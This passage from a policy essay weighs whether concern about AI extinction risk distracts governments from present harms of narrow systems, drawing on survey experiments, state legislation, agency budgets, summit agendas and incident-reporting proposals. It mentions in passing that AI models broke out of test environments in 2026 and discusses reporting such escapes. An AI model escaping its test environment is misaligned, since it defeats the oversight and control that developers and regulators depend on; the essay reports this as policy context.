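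The opposite complaint is that governments busy with biased software may fail to prepare for something much worse. Price and Connelly come close to making it in *Nature and the machines*, their reply to the editorial. They argue that an influential journal should consider what happens if it is wrong, and that *Nature* had not. If governments followed its advice and the danger turned out to be real, they would have lost years of preparation. That is a fair demand, but people who fear extinction should also consider what happens if they are wrong, since their mistakes could hurt a woman with a false debt by drawing attention away from her.

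*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate the policy debate, companies to steer it towards the future, and politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harm.

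Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either claim. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it probably caused much of the fear too. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks. And Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help people whom a model would otherwise insult, but do nothing about a model that escapes.

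Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to ban superintelligence, so he has a stake in the answer. The California example is also weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many deepfake bills Newsom would have signed without SB 1047. Still, critics who say that one concern displaces another should provide evidence that it does.

### What frightening headlines did to other worries

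Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

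One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

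The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Statement rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
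| AI can cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

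The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, although the effect was less certain when the June experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The only result that supports the distraction claim came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would be less serious. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is possible but a drop like the one in May is unlikely.

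People in all groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, from a campaigner's perspective, that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

This is good evidence about readers but little evidence about governments. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister with room for one AI bill this year has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings. Nor was anyone in the experiment deciding whom to hire or what to investigate after three years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes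 the same reservation. It finds that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

### What legislators passed

American state legislatures offer a better test because they pass many AI laws and researchers track them. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July. Of more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and similar products, 14 became law. At least six of the laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state to pass a full safety law for frontier models, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

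A count of laws is a crude measure of attention, since one frontier bill can take up more of a legislature's time than several chatbot bills. But if fear of superintelligence dominated state lawmaking, the states would be unlikely to have produced this list. It better fits the opposite complaint, that dealing with products already on sale leaves little time to prepare for superintelligence.

One part of the record does look bad for people harmed by narrow systems. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, including a drastic cut to Colorado's 2024 act before it had done much good. The retreat had already started in 2025, when legislators moved away from impact assessments and towards simply requiring that people be told they were dealing with AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025).

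Superintelligence probably did not draw state legislators' attention away from audits for employers. The Trump administration's order of December 2025 against burdensome state AI laws said that rules on child safety should be left alone, so a legislator who wanted to avoid federal opposition would have chosen rules on chatbots for teenagers over audits for employers. The administration also opposed state laws on frontier models.

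Much the same happened in Brussels, where the wish for economic growth weakened the rules for both hiring software and general-purpose models. The EU postponed its rules for hiring software, officially because standards were missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times* that adds fears about competitiveness. Neither reason suggests that general-purpose models, whose rules went ahead, had drawn attention away from hiring software. The same investigation found that shortages of staff and money had held back enforcement, including against the developers of frontier models.

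### Budgets and staff

The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the few that governments have published for work on the most capable AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million for the last four years is about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for that period, and a sixth of what the Met Office, the national weather service, gets.

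HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, equal to two years of its planned budget. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. The large sums went to security, which covers present cyberattacks as well as future loss of control. Nothing in the package was specifically for people a department's software had misjudged.

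The EU's AI Office spreads its staff more widely, and the figures vary with who is counting and when.

| Team | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Over 150 | Early 2025, Voss |
| EU AI Office, total | About 85 | Early 2025, Voss |
| EU AI Office, total | Over 140 | 2026, European Commission |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Over 40 | 2026, European Commission |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | July 2026, Politis |

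Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, used the early figures to argue that a single country had five times the EU's capacity, since only about 30 of the 85 were implementing the AI Act. The Commission's numbers come from its reply to another member, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports. Between 36 and just over 40 of the 71 people were in the safety unit, depending on the count, so the office was dividing its enforcement staff fairly evenly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* adds that the Commission expects to create about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. That would still leave the safety side well short of the 160 supervisors by 2030 that one study recommended, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

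Comparable figures are hard to find for regulators that oversee how AI is used. AI budgets don't include a tribunal judge who hears a discrimination claim about ranking software, or a data protection officer who spends one day a week on algorithms. A comparison of "AI spending" will therefore undercount the work on present harms. The undercount doesn't mean this work is well funded. New York's consumer agency blamed a lack of resources for its weak enforcement of the hiring law, and most EU countries were late in naming even a contact point.

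Government spending on frontier models is too small to explain much neglect of narrow systems. The Dutch government has paid more than 1.7 billion euros in compensation for the childcare scandal, roughly six times the UK institute's planned four-year budget. Estonia's whole national AI strategy cost a fraction of the institute's budget. The Dutch government could have limited repayments to what parents were overpaid without using any engineers.

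Competition for skilled people is more serious. An engineer who can test a model for hacking ability could also test it for bias, and very few such engineers will work for government pay. AISI, the British institute, has more than 100 technical staff and has stopped studying bias, so its focus determines what those staff look for.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The British government organised its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park around catastrophic risk. Three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. Their defence depends on governments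 dealing with present harms at home, which Britain mostly left to regulators with their existing powers.

The next summits quickly changed subject. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to release any model they could not keep within those limits. But South Korea had also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda. In February 2025, France called its Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, citing national security and global governance, according to Startups Magazine. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI to more countries.

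Catastrophic risk lost its place at the summits in little more than a year, and most of the attention it had received went to investment and adoption. Present harms gained some attention, since the Paris programme covered both work and public-interest AI, but neither meeting gave any government a new duty to protect job applicants.

The subject came back when models began breaking out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and Uuk reports that 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports it. Burnham's plan for the G20 is part of the same revival. President Trump, however, has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Over these three years the agenda followed events: first ChatGPT, then the race for investment, then the escapes. Arguments about which risk deserves attention seem to have had much less influence.

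### Measures that serve both aims

Some researchers deny that the two concerns are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a general AI with hostile goals. Brauner and Chan wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. For example, people who have received false debt notices from a government are less likely to trust its warnings in an emergency.

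Several measures could help both a benefit claimant and a regulator of frontier models.

| Measure | Use against present harm | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows that one method is producing many false debts | Shows that a model has left its test environment |
| Independent audit | Checks whether software rejects one group more often | Checks a developer's claims about safety |
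| Liability | Lets a victim recover money from the firm at fault | Gives a developer a reason to fix faults before release |
| Security | Protects claimants' records | Protects a model's weights from theft |
| Technical staff in government | Can question a vendor about errors | Can test a model before release |

The benefit varies by row. Liability helps a rejected applicant much more than the victims of an epidemic, whose claims would bankrupt any company they sued. Audits for the two kinds of risk may check very different things. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the Illinois law requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and OpenAI endorsed it. The law covers catastrophic risk, so an auditor could approve a model that ranks disabled applicants last. New York's hiring audits don't cover catastrophic risk.

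Other measures compete directly. Researchers who look for bias want wide access to models and training data, while people who worry about theft want to restrict it. A compute threshold exempts small firms, which helps a safety regulator with 40 staff but does not protect someone rejected by a small firm's software. A legislature that spends a session on licences for frontier models has less time to work on a right to appeal.

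### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way to cooperate despite such conflicts, two years before the argument became so public. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas studied existential risk at Cambridge. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular rule, each for their own reasons. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached such an agreement despite having very different ideas of where rights come from.

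Stix and Maas recommend the method when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They suggest using it for military AI, the integrity of public debate, protection from hidden manipulation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. For example, a campaigner and a philosopher could both vote to restrict manipulative software, the campaigner because it exploits consumers now and the philosopher because she fears that a future government could use it to make its values permanent.

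Stix and Maas's historical evidence is suggestive, but it consists of a few chosen cases. In their account, nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to shape policy after quarrelling in public in 2003, while scientists who united against missile defence helped to prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The superpowers also had their own reasons to sign that treaty. Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of the kind they propose may break down when the technology changes, or may end a debate that would have led both sides to something better. They think the worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything.

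Incident reporting is a good test, because almost everyone in the debate says they want it. Suppose one group worries about benefit claimants and another about escaped models, and both support a law under which organisations must "report serious AI incidents". They would soon disagree about the details:

- **Who reports?** The first group means the department or employer that uses the software. The second means the developer.
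- **What is an incident?** An escape happens on a particular day and may hurt nobody. Bias can harm thousands of people without any single event, and may appear only in yearly figures.
- **How fast?** A regulator needs to hear about an escape within hours or days. A pattern of wrongful refusals takes months to establish.
- **Who can read the report?** Claimants need it published so that they can appeal. Publishing the details of an escape might help somebody repeat it.

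A law that ignored these differences would probably satisfy only one group. California's SB 53 doesn't cover most escapes, because they hurt nobody, or false debts. But the two groups could agree on a law with two lists. The first would require developers to report any escape from a test environment quickly and in confidence. The second would require departments and employers to publish their error rates every year, and to report at once when a court or tribunal rejects their method. That last duty would have caught Robodebt, because its managers kept losing appeals, even though they did not regard false debts as an incident.

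The agreement would therefore pass the test, but both sides would have to compromise. Those worried about escaped models would have to vote for yearly figures on benefit refusals, and those worried about claimants would have to vote for confidential reports from AI companies. A single office could receive both, which would save money on lawyers and computer systems, but it would still need equality specialists for the figures and security engineers for the company reports. If the government funded only half of those posts, the office's staff would end up arguing about the same priorities again.
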